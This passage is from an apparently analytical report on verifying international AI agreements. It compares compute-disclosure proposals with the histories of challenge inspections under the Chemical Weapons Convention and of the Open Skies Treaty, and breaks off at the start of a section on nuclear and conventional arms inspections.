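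Even then, they could not prove that no other team exists. Harack and colleagues point out that a government could staff secret work with loyal people and keep them away from interviewers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, but that would help mainly at companies the inspectors already know about.

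The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because of a similar problem. Offensive and defensive research are hard to tell apart, and to do so verifiers would have had to gather information from the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

### A rule that needs company records

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log and disclose how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can see whether a company is shifting it away from making models more capable. The proposal falls somewhere between a limit on computing and a ban on research.

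Each company would keep a database covering all the compute it uses. For a research job, the entry would record who ran it, on what type of chip, for how long, and with which code and datasets. For inference, it would record the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

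The company would then convert the compute from its different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish each category's share of compute, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. In the paper's examples, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute on capabilities, while one that is slowing down uses 20% on capabilities and 51% on serving customers.

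The public would see only a few percentages and some project descriptions, although competitors would learn something about a company's priorities even from these. The auditor would need to see much more. Two experiments can use the same chips for the same number of hours but belong in different categories because they have different purposes, so the auditor would have to look at the code, the data or the results.

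Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt category for research that greatly improves their models. But an auditor would still have to judge each doubtful project, and a company might drop a useful safety project for fear that the auditor would count it as capabilities work. The auditor could therefore end up steering lawful research without ever giving an order.

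The same records would be much more dangerous to share between rival countries, because the inspectors might answer to a government with AI developers of its own.

### How AI differs from missiles and chemicals

Unlike a missile, an AI chip can switch from forbidden to permitted work within a day, and it looks the same afterwards. Nuclear inspectors can also take environmental samples to look for traces of past activity, but a finished computation may leave no useful evidence unless someone kept a record or the model is found. This is why AI proposals rely so heavily on logs, and why trusted inspectors or equipment would need to be in place while the work is going on.

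AI inspections also carry a different risk of theft from missile inspections. An inspector can learn a lot about a missile but can't take it away, whereas an inspector at a data centre might leave with a copy of a model's weights or a memorised training method, and the owner might never find out. Harack and colleagues note that it is difficult to show convincingly that nobody has copied a set of data. A country that suspects a leak may therefore be unable to confirm it, and an honest inspectorate may be unable to prove that it wasn't responsible.

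Some differences make verification easier. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, so governments have an unusually narrow supply chain to watch. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars, whereas a cyberweapon could be built on ordinary hardware worth a few hundred dollars.

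But governments spent decades working out how to verify a ban on chemical weapons, and AI methods change within months. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on operations could hold indefinitely, because algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

Checks can also go out of date. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips works only while large training runs need fast ones. Scher and Thiergart expect recomputation and inspectors with access to code to hold up better when training methods change. But reading code is among the most intrusive checks, and recomputation is safe only if both sides can trust the machine that does it. An agreement that began with chip counts might need deeper access within a few years to verify the same thing, and each revision would give a government that wanted its rival's secrets another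 chance to ask for them.

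## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention limit challenge inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Since it took effect in 1997, any member has been able to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The negotiators worried that governments would use this right to spy on or harass each other, so they limited it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the convention set up, have made thousands of routine inspections but apparently no challenge inspections.

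### Second thoughts in Washington

In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then US vice-president, presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* describes the draft's approach to suspected sites as essentially "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union immediately dismissed it. While Moscow refused, the Americans had little need to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites. In August 1987, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

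By 1990 the United States was reviewing its own proposal and would not state a firm position. Writing that December in the same issue of a specialist bulletin as Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990), the Swedish diplomat Johan Molander reported that other Western governments increasingly feared Washington was moving towards a right to refuse inspections. The Americans, he wrote, were "now finally coming round to not taking yes for an answer". They had backed away from their own demands in much the same way during the talks on the 1987 missile treaty.

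China wanted to confine inspections to sites relevant to the treaty and have a council of member states examine each request first. Molander objected that this review would give a violator time to clear out the site. He also argued that the council would have no independent information about whether a site was relevant, so its members would vote according to how much they liked the countries involved. No other delegation supported the substance of the Chinese proposal. Many non-aligned countries were willing to accept mandatory inspections, but only if the new organisation ran them rather than the accuser's observers.

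Britain was the most confident about challenge inspections. A British minister told the conference that there was no site in the United Kingdom that inspectors could not have access to. Britain had as many military secrets as most countries, including nuclear ones, but it had spent several years practising inspections at its own sites.

The United States eventually moved towards the British approach, and in July 1991 it jointly proposed a text on challenge inspections with Britain, Australia and Japan. Australia offered a compromise draft of the whole treaty in March 1992, and the chairman of the talks produced a final text that June. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the convention.

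### Managed access

Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, drew on six practice inspections. In the early ones, the hosts made the inspectors argue for every small increase in access. Inspectors who had argued their way into a building and found it empty became more suspicious and demanded to see more.

So at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the British tried letting the inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers to enter. Some of the bunkers they picked contained nuclear weapons. The hosts covered the sensitive features before letting anyone in, while the inspectors made sure that nobody carried anything out. The inspectors did not learn what the whole site held, but the hosts could not have predicted which bunkers to clear of any chemical weapons.

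At a site that made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and let the inspectors enter up to 20% of them. Even with a nuclear scientist on the team, the inspectors could not work out what the building was for. Cooper thought that letting the inspectors choose the zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. That seems too strong, because visiting eight zones out of forty gives only a 20% chance of finding something hidden in a single zone. The chance rises to 69% if the forbidden activity takes up five zones, so the method is better at finding a production line than a few hidden shells.

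The final treaty adopted much of this under the name managed access. Its annex on the subject, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists measures that the inspected state may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off data displays
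- restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a given number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in some other way. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The state may not use national security as an excuse to hide a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable, avoid looking for irrelevant information and discard any they collect by accident.

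Experts at a workshop in 2002 were less enthusiastic about these rules than Cooper. According to the proceedings, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, ed., 2002), managed access offers inspectors few if any benefits, and they naturally become suspicious when a host asks for a lot of it. Some protections can also make the evidence worse. For example, the OPCW analyses samples with software that hides part of the result. At the strictest setting, the chemist sees only a yes or no, and cannot tell whether the match is exact or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores chemicals not on the treaty's lists, so it would miss a new nerve agent.

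Managed access works at a chemical plant because the secrets and the evidence are often in different places. Inspectors lose little when the plant covers a computer if they can still swab the reaction vessels. At a data centre, the computer may be the evidence, so an AI agreement could more easily copy the Convention's random selection of rooms than its practice of letting sites cover equipment.

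### One inspection by the clock

The workshop's participants discussed a hypothetical case. American intelligence suspects that a small republic is making nerve agents at a 700-acre industrial complex, partly because a worker told an American doctor so. At 7:45 on a Monday morning, the United States sends an inspection request to the OPCW's director-general and the 41 states on its Executive Council, which oversees compliance.

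The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, and the suspected violation. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. These requirements, together with a duty to avoid unfounded requests, protect the inspected state from searches that aren't based on a specific suspicion. But the treaty sets no standard of evidence, and the United States doesn't have to reveal its sources. It can also withhold the exact location for a while, which helps preserve surprise.

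Under Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The two countries in the dispute may not vote, and abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead. If both countries sit on the council, the inspection goes ahead if nine other members abstain or are absent.

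This rule strongly favours the requesting state, because the inspection proceeds unless the council objects. China had wanted nearly the reverse. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), concludes that a requested inspection would happen almost automatically. In the workshop's story, the council meets at one o'clock, lacks the votes to stop the inspection, and lets the preparations continue.

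The director-general then chooses a team, which may not include nationals of either country. That protects the inspected state from its accuser. In the invented case, the team needs 30 inspectors, but the only two daily flights have ten free seats each. Once the team is on its way, the following limits apply to an undeclared site.

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened | Whom the rule mainly protects |
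|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The inspected state has learned which site it must open | Requesting state, because the notice is short |
| 12 | The inspected state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site | Requesting state |
| 24 | The inspected state has accepted the proposed boundary or offered another | Inspected state |
| 36 | The team has reached the boundary | Requesting state |
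| 108 | The team has access inside the boundary | Inspected state, which gains time, though it cannot delay for ever |
| 192 | The inspection is over, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it | Inspected state |

The 192 hours consist of the 108-hour limit on delay and the 84-hour limit on the inspection. A host that used all the time available could keep inspectors out for five days after learning the location. Hosts must open declared sites faster. At a declared chemical factory, for example, the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may then take no more than three hours.

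Much of the delay comes from arguing over the boundary. The host can propose a different one, but it must enclose the whole area the requesting state asked for. A wider boundary keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings during negotiations and gives a cheating host more places to hide things. If the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the host's boundary applies. The inspectors can still enter the area originally requested, so the host gains time but cannot keep them out altogether.

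Meanwhile, a cheating host might drive the evidence away. Until the inspectors arrive, the host may keep its own record of departing vehicles. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this arrangement "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors then take over the exits, where they can photograph traffic and check lorries. They can also take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. But they may not search people or private cars on the way out, which protects employees' privacy but leaves an obvious way to smuggle out documents.

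Once inside, the inspectors negotiate access to each building. The host must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches.

The requesting state may also send an observer, who can talk to the inspectors and call their own government. The observer reassures that state that the inspection was thorough, but may also be a spy. The inspected state can therefore refuse the observer, although the final report will mention the refusal. In one British rehearsal, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts kept the observer in a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

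The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and show the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The host can ask them not to circulate confidential details. The final report, which goes to every member, must describe how much access the host gave, so a host that hides too much will at least have to explain why. The council then considers whether there was a violation and whether the request was an abuse. If the request was an abuse, the council may consider making the requesting state pay some of the costs, which is a mild penalty for a government that has had three days of access to a rival's laboratory.

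### What the rehearsals showed

By 2002 at least eight countries had held practice challenge inspections, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, the United States and Britain. Britain's main lesson was that even the most sensitive building can be opened to some form of access if the hosts prepare carefully. Inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who resisted everything, but also of overly helpful hosts, who they felt were leading them.

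Inspectors also faced more mundane practical problems. At a rehearsal in Brazil, none of them spoke Portuguese, and those who spoke Spanish understood about three-quarters of what they heard. At a chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a shift change, and dozens of vehicles left at once. At US military sites, the hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible. The OPCW estimated that a team would have time to collect and analyse at most seven samples on site, so the team would need to know fairly precisely where to look.

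These exercises are good evidence that governments can protect secrets during an inspection, but weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a violator. The teams usually had about ten people, a third as many as in the workshop's scenario, and a government rehearsing at its own site has little reason to obstruct the exercise. The workshop's participants thought a real violator would probably refuse entry to any building that contained chemical weapons, since refusing would do less political damage than being found out.

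### A right that nobody used

In the early 1990s some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year, according to another chapter in Thakur and Haru. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that there had been none by 2014, when the OPCW began investigating new reports of chemical attacks in Syria, and that members avoided the procedure in that case too. Any later request would have gone to the whole Executive Council, so it would have been hard to keep secret, and none seems to have come to light by late 2026.

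Members of the treaty did suspect one another of violations. At a members' conference in 2003, the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapon. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty, but neither government asked for a challenge inspection.

Asada thinks the Americans feared that if they demanded an inspection in Iran, Iran could demand one in the United States. A US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, but refusing would break the treaty. The Americans may also have feared an inconclusive result. The public might have taken a failure to find weapons as proof of Iran's innocence, making it harder for the United States to justify acting alone against Iran. A request might also have revealed intelligence sources.

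These fears are plausible, but they are mostly inferences from the American position. They also don't explain why dozens of other members, many with less to fear from being inspected in return, made no requests either. Some of them probably found easier ways to settle their doubts, since several used the convention's procedure for asking another state to explain itself.

Syria is the best-documented case. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led Western governments to threaten air strikes. When reports of further attacks appeared in 2014, the director-general set up two special missions with the Syrian government's consent, one to investigate the attacks and the other to examine gaps in Syria's declaration of its weapons. According to Trapp, members seem to have feared that a formal challenge inspection would be too politically risky, and that a badly executed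 one could damage the procedure itself.

The missions obtained useful evidence, but they depended on what Syria and later Russia would support. Russia's protection of Syria mattered most after investigators had established the facts. When investigators from a joint UN-OPCW mission began to blame Syrian forces for some of the attacks, Russia vetoed the mission's renewal in the UN Security Council, and the OPCW's Executive Council could not agree on a response. Russia could not have vetoed a challenge inspection, but it could have made the findings much less useful.

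Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States, Britain and France should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, under a separate Executive Council decision and found no banned chemicals. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit. A challenge inspection would have cut that to about five days.

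To deal with the risk of retaliation, Greengarden suggests that several countries make a joint request. If Syria then demanded an inspection of the United States, Greengarden expects that the Executive Council would probably reject the demand as frivolous. That seems too optimistic, because the voting rule that would protect an American request would also protect a Syrian one. With the United States unable to vote, the Council could not block the Syrian request if any ten other members abstained or stayed away.

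The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some governments from cheating, which could explain why the right has gone unused, but there is no good way to count violations that never happened. The threat did not stop Syria, which the joint investigation held responsible for attacks carried out while it was a member. Britain has argued that challenge inspections would deter better if members used them regularly. India disagrees, and has compared them to entering someone else's house, which it said should not be routine.

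### Did the safeguards make it unusable?

The vote to stop an inspection probably doesn't explain why members have never requested a challenge inspection, since it is so hard to win. In 2013 the Executive Council told the OPCW to inspect any further site that a member linked to the Syrian weapons programme, unless the director-general thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The council had no power to stop such an inspection, yet members never used this procedure either.

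Managed access may be more to blame than the five-day delay. The more a host can cover, the more likely an inspection is to be inconclusive, which is one of the outcomes governments apparently feared. The delay is less serious than it looks because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up and modern instruments can find traces afterwards. A similar delay would matter more for AI, since a developer could delete a training run's records in much less than five days.

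The requirement to state a suspicion may have done the most to discourage requests. It protects states from arbitrary searches, but it also turns every request into a public accusation. In 1989 Britain proposed an "ad hoc" inspection that a state could request without alleging a violation. Developing countries rejected it, partly because they thought it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. That left no option between the routine inspection of a declared site and a formal accusation. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained such an option for nuclear sites, which lets its inspectors look into an inconsistency without alleging a breach.

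No member has requested a challenge inspection, so the lack of abuse is little evidence that the safeguards work. Asada suggests that a member could make the first request for an inspection of a friendly country. Participants in Tucker's workshop wanted one or two inspections a year, but they warned that an unfounded request could do as much damage as no requests at all.

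## How did the Open Skies Treaty limit observation flights, and why did the United States and Russia leave?

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. They made more than 1,500 of these flights between 2002 and 2020, whereas no government appears to have used its right to a challenge inspection. The treaty limits how much detail the cameras can capture but, in principle, allows flights over any part of a member's territory. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after years of disputes that were more about flight routes than cameras.

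### Moscow's change of mind

In June 1955, a panel of American experts proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hesitated, then came to support the plan because it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States.

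President Dwight Eisenhower presented the plan at a summit in Geneva on 21 July, proposing that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to take as many aerial photographs as they liked. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to study the idea, but Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected it at the buffet afterwards. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, by the American diplomat Bohlen (1955), records Khrushchev saying that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had. Eisenhower later recalled him calling the plan a "bald espionage plot". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower telling his advisers that Khrushchev also considered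 the plan mainly propaganda.

Khrushchev had a point on both counts. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than the United States, so equal numbers of flights would have revealed more to Washington than to Moscow. The plan also did not require either side to give up any weapons. In August 1957, after Western governments had proposed flights over larger areas, Moscow accused American commanders of wanting to locate the "most important industrial and communications centers" in the Soviet Union to prepare an attack. In 2020, American officials made much the same accusation against Russia.

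The Soviet Union was open to some kinds of flight. In November 1956 it offered to consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. In 1958 it suggested that each country's own crews take the pictures while the other side's representatives watched. But the two sides never agreed on which zones to open. Meanwhile, American U-2 spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union without permission, and satellites soon took over much of their work.

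President George H. W. Bush revived the plan in May 1989. *Pravda* dismissed his ideas as "offers from the past", but in September the Soviet foreign minister accepted the plan in principle. Flights threatened Moscow less than they had in 1955, because satellites had been photographing its bases for nearly thirty years, and Mikhail Gorbachev was promoting openness at home. European governments were negotiating cuts in their armies, and countries without satellites wanted to verify the cuts themselves.

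This was still not enough for an agreement. In 1990 Soviet negotiators insisted that only Soviet aircraft fly over Soviet territory, and disagreed with NATO about quotas and sensors. The Warsaw Pact wanted a common fleet of aircraft and a common centre to process the images. Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up, so political change probably did more than any safeguard to make it acceptable. The final text still partly met the earlier demands, because a host can insist on supplying the aircraft and every member can obtain the pictures. The treaty took effect in 2002, once Russia had ratified it.

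### The rules of a flight

The table lists the main limits in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002). The abuses in the last column are mostly inferences from the rules.

| Limit | What the treaty requires | Abuse it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Each member must accept a fixed number of flights a year and may not make more than it accepts | Harassing a country with constant flights, or watching others while staying closed |
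| Notice | Visitors announce their arrival at least 72 hours ahead and finish within 96 hours of arriving | Surprise flights that a host might mistake for an attack |
| Agreed flight plan | Visitors submit a route after arriving and wait at least 24 hours before flying it; they may not circle a single point | Wandering towards secret sites or lingering over them |
| Host observers | Two monitors and an interpreter fly with the visitors, usually with another monitor at each sensor station | Using cameras off the route or operating forbidden equipment |
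| Host's aircraft | The host may insist on supplying the aircraft | Hiding extra sensors in the visitors' own aircraft |
| Sensor types and caps | Cameras and video may resolve 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar 3 metres; equipment for intercepting signals is illegal | Eavesdropping and detailed technical spying |
| Joint certification | Any member may help to examine a type of aircraft and its sensors, and the host may inspect them again before a flight | Fitting a better camera than the visitors declared |
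| Shared images | Any member may obtain copies of the images from any flight | Doctoring pictures or showing only the convenient ones |

Flight quotas roughly followed country size. *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (Richter, 2020) reports that the United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia, which shared its quota with Belarus. Germany, France and Britain had 12 each, and Portugal had two. No country could use more than half its flights on any one country, so the United States could fly over Russia at most 21 times a year. This protected Russia from heavy observation by a single rival, but not by an alliance. NATO members did not observe each other, so they could use their quotas on Russia and its neighbours. Together they could make all 42 flights allowed over Russia, while far fewer flights crossed the United States.

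Under the Open Skies Treaty, visitors revealed their route only after they arrived, so the host had about a day to hide anything movable, whereas a host can have five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Open Skies host could request a different route only because of bad weather, airfield problems or a breach of the treaty's rules, and the change could not put any part of the country off limits. If the two sides failed to agree within eight hours, the visitors could go home and keep the flight for later.

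A host that supplied the aircraft could cheat too, for example by fitting a poor camera. The treaty therefore requires such a host to provide every permitted type of sensor at the full permitted quality. The visitors may inspect the sensors and bring their own people on board.

Covers that open only from outside the aircraft keep the cameras shut on the way into and out of the observed country. The crew may not transmit pictures during the flight, and afterwards they must seal the film in front of both sides. Members also promise to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but monitors on the aircraft cannot check whether they do.

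### What a camera can see at 30 centimetres

Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, two crates half a metre apart look separate, but crates 20 centimetres apart merge into one shape. A battle tank about 3.6 metres wide and 7 metres long measures roughly 12 by 23 of these 30-centimetre units, which is enough to distinguish it from a troop carrier. A person seen from above appears as only one or two spots, so an analyst may notice people standing in the open but cannot recognise anyone. The letters on a number plate are far too small to read.

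Richter lists tanks, artillery, aircraft, helicopters and types of missile among the things an analyst can tell apart in photographs from the flights. The photographs cannot show a radar's emissions or the software in a guidance system, which are often the more valuable secrets.

Resolution depends on height as well as the camera. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres. Members therefore have to work out the lowest height at which each camera stays within the cap. If the aircraft flies below that height, the host can forbid the crew to use the camera.

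The treaty's cap on image resolution lost much of its importance as commercial satellite images improved. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that companies sell satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. But aircraft can fly below the clouds, and they don't have to wait for an orbit to bring them over a site. The flights also gave countries without satellites their own images, so they didn't have to rely on what an ally chose to share.

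### Who flew over whom

About 500 of the 1,500 flights went over Russia and Belarus, and American crews took part in about 200 of them. Russia flew over the United States only about 70 times between 2002 and 2016. In 2019 there were 18 American flights over Russia and seven Russian flights over the United States. These figures come from Richter, and the Russian Foreign Ministry similarly reports five or six Russian flights over the United States in an average year. The imbalance was partly Russia's own choice, because it used most of its quota on Europe, but it is still hard to argue from these numbers that Russia was getting the better deal.

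Western governments flew more often in crises. Between March and July 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, they made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American aircraft made three survey flights over Crimea and eastern Ukraine that year. In December 2018, after Russian forces seized Ukrainian ships near the Kerch Strait, all the governments involved agreed to a special flight, although a dispute had stopped ordinary flights all year. The pictures did not stop the war, but they were hard to dismiss as forgeries because both sides had been on board.

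### Disputes over routes

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian region of about 15,000 square kilometres between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight spent several hours over it, and the authorities had to close local airspace to other traffic. Poland had broken no rule, since the treaty allowed flights of up to 5,000 kilometres over western Russia and set no separate limit for Kaliningrad. Russia then announced a limit of 500 kilometres on flights over Kaliningrad. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia said the Polish flight had endangered civil aviation, while other members complained that the limit broke the treaty and reduced coverage of an important area.

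The complaint about the treaty seems right, because no member could change the rules alone. It is less clear how much the limit reduced coverage. Cameras may photograph the ground up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft, so a 500-kilometre flight could in principle cover 50,000 square kilometres, more than three times the area of the region. In practice, clouds and slanting views would reduce that. Richter concludes that the flights could still serve their purpose. In February 2020, Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team fly 505 kilometres over the region. Davis suggests that Russia may have hoped the flight would influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

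The other long dispute concerned a rule that keeps aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. In 2008 Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent, and in 2010 it began to apply the rule along its border with them. The United States and other members still regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty, so they thought the rule did not apply. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights in 2012. The dispute later prevented members from agreeing on quotas, and no regular flights took place anywhere in 2018, even though the treaty continues the previous year's quotas when members cannot agree on new ones.

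The dispute was mainly about whether flying over the strip, or staying out of it, implied that the two regions were countries. Access to the strip mattered little for observation, since the cameras could see well beyond ten kilometres.

Turkey also restricted access, refusing a Russian flight near its border with Syria in February 2016. Russia protested that the treaty allowed members to observe any point on each other's territory, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. By then Russia had been restricting flights over Kaliningrad for about two years. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American-Canadian route that crossed a large military exercise in Siberia. It cited flight safety and said the Americans had rejected another time.

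The United States had begun to retaliate in 2017. It limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, restricted flights over Alaska, and stopped letting Russian crews stay overnight at two of its air bases. Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields American crews could use.

Both governments openly defended their restrictions, so the facts are not much in doubt. They disagreed about whether the restrictions were legal and how much they mattered. The State Department expressed serious concern about Russian compliance in its public reports from 2005 to 2017, but did not formally find a violation until the 2018 report, the first written entirely under Donald Trump. By then the Kaliningrad limit was four years old and the border dispute was eight, so the finding probably reflected a change in American policy more than a change in Russian conduct.

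### Did Russia use the flights to choose targets?

In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Moscow appeared to be using images from the flights to prepare attacks with precision weapons on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. According to The Moscow Times (2020), he accused Russia of turning the treaty into "a tool of intimidation and threat". Another American official had already complained that a Russian flight over Washington in 2017 illegally observed important political and military sites.

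Richter replied that Americans had agreed to every Russian route, inspected the cameras and flown with the crews, and that the accusations had no factual basis. This is a good answer to the claim that the Washington flight was illegal, but a weaker answer to Pompeo's claim. An escort could confirm that a Russian crew used a legal camera on an agreed route, but not whether analysts in Moscow later used the pictures to plan an attack.

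Pompeo's claim was also weaker than it sounded. His use of "appears" suggests that he was drawing an inference. The flights may have helped Russian planners a little, but ending them could hardly keep the locations of power stations secret, because a government can find them in commercial satellite images.

### Two withdrawals

The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left on 22 November. The Trump administration said that Russia was not complying and that American satellites took better pictures. It did not claim a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to justify suspending the treaty immediately. Only Georgia had claimed one. Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and promised to keep the treaty going. FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control* adds that some American decision-makers had questioned why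 Russia was allowed to make observation flights at all. They objected to reciprocity itself, so better Russian behaviour over Kaliningrad would not have satisfied them.

Russia then worried about the images that the remaining members could still collect. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Moscow asked them to promise in writing not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States and not to block flights over American bases on their territory. In late December 2020 it gave them until 1 January to accept. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw. The Biden administration decided in May not to rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December.

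Moscow's fear that American allies might pass their images of Russia to Washington was reasonable, whether or not there was evidence of a leak. Sharing images with every member had been fair while the United States was also open to flights. Once it left, its allies could still photograph Russia, but Russia could no longer fly over American territory. Still, Russia did not try very hard to save the treaty. It had stopped its own flights and introduced quarantine rules, officially because of Covid-19, that made foreign flights practically impossible.

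The treaty still exists in 2026. The OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's meetings, lists 32 members (*Open Skies Consultative Commission*). Before Russia left, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that the treaty would lose its rationale without Russia. Most of the remaining members are allies with little reason to photograph one another. Belarus is the main exception. A Belarusian diplomat said that the American and Russian withdrawals had removed 80% of the area the treaty covered (BelTA, *MFA*, 2025). Belarus has no observation aircraft, and Germany and Romania refused to discuss lending it one.

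Governments also still watch other countries from outside their borders. In October 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik used flight data to follow an American reconnaissance aircraft circling around the Kaliningrad region (*US Spy Aircraft Circles Around Kaliningrad Region for Over 3 Hours*, 2026). The treaty covered only flights over a member's territory, so it would not have put Russian monitors on such a flight even when both countries were members.

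### Limits on the camera and access to the map

The history of Open Skies partly supports the idea that limits built into an instrument hold better than limits on where people may take it. The worst disputes were about Kaliningrad, the Georgian border, Siberia and Hawaii, while neither Richter nor Davis reports a proven case of a camera that exceeded the resolution cap. Both sides can measure a camera's resolution by flying over a target on the ground, but measurement can't settle a political disagreement such as whether Abkhazia is a country.

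But comparing the camera limits with the rules on territory makes the camera limits look more effective than they were. The treaty set few limits on where aircraft could fly, and its main rule about territory was that observers could see all of it. Host countries broke that rule, so the part of the treaty that failed was mostly a guarantee of access, not a restriction on observers. The cap on image resolution was also easy to keep, because the United States and Russia already had satellites and so had little reason to sneak better cameras onto aircraft. Infrared scanners and radar, which can work at night, had not come into use by the time the United States gave notice that it would withdraw.

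Politics also affected the approval and use of the instruments. The United States delayed certifying Russian digital cameras for a long time in 2013 and again in September 2018. A host country could also make a permitted camera less useful by requiring planes to fly high, and Russia maintained a special minimum altitude over Chechnya until 2016. An AI agreement would give governments more opportunities to interfere, since chips and monitoring software change faster than aerial cameras and each new version would need approval.

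Limits that both sides can test in advance seem to hold better than access that a host has to grant again for every visit. A meter that reports only total chip-hours, and that both governments have examined, would probably cause fewer disputes than a right to enter any data centre on request. The two governments would still argue about what the other side did with the readings. Negotiators should assume that a government will use whatever it lawfully receives for any purpose it likes, and should settle in advance who may keep or receive the records after a member leaves.

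Disputes about territory could also block an AI agreement, even if the United States and China trusted every device used to verify it. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. If an agreement required inspections of those factories, the two governments would have to decide who could consent to them. In 2018, a dispute over a ten-kilometre strip in the Caucasus similarly stopped Open Skies flights across Europe.

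## How did nuclear and conventional arms treaties protect secrets from inspectors?

The Open Skies treaty kept foreign observers in an aircraft. Other agreements let inspectors live outside a missile factory, search army bases and walk among the centrifuges of a uranium plant. Most of these agreements fixed in advance how often inspectors could visit and what they could see, and governments seem to have kept most of their secrets. A deal on biological sites postponed many of those rules and broke down within a few years.

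### Living at the factory gate

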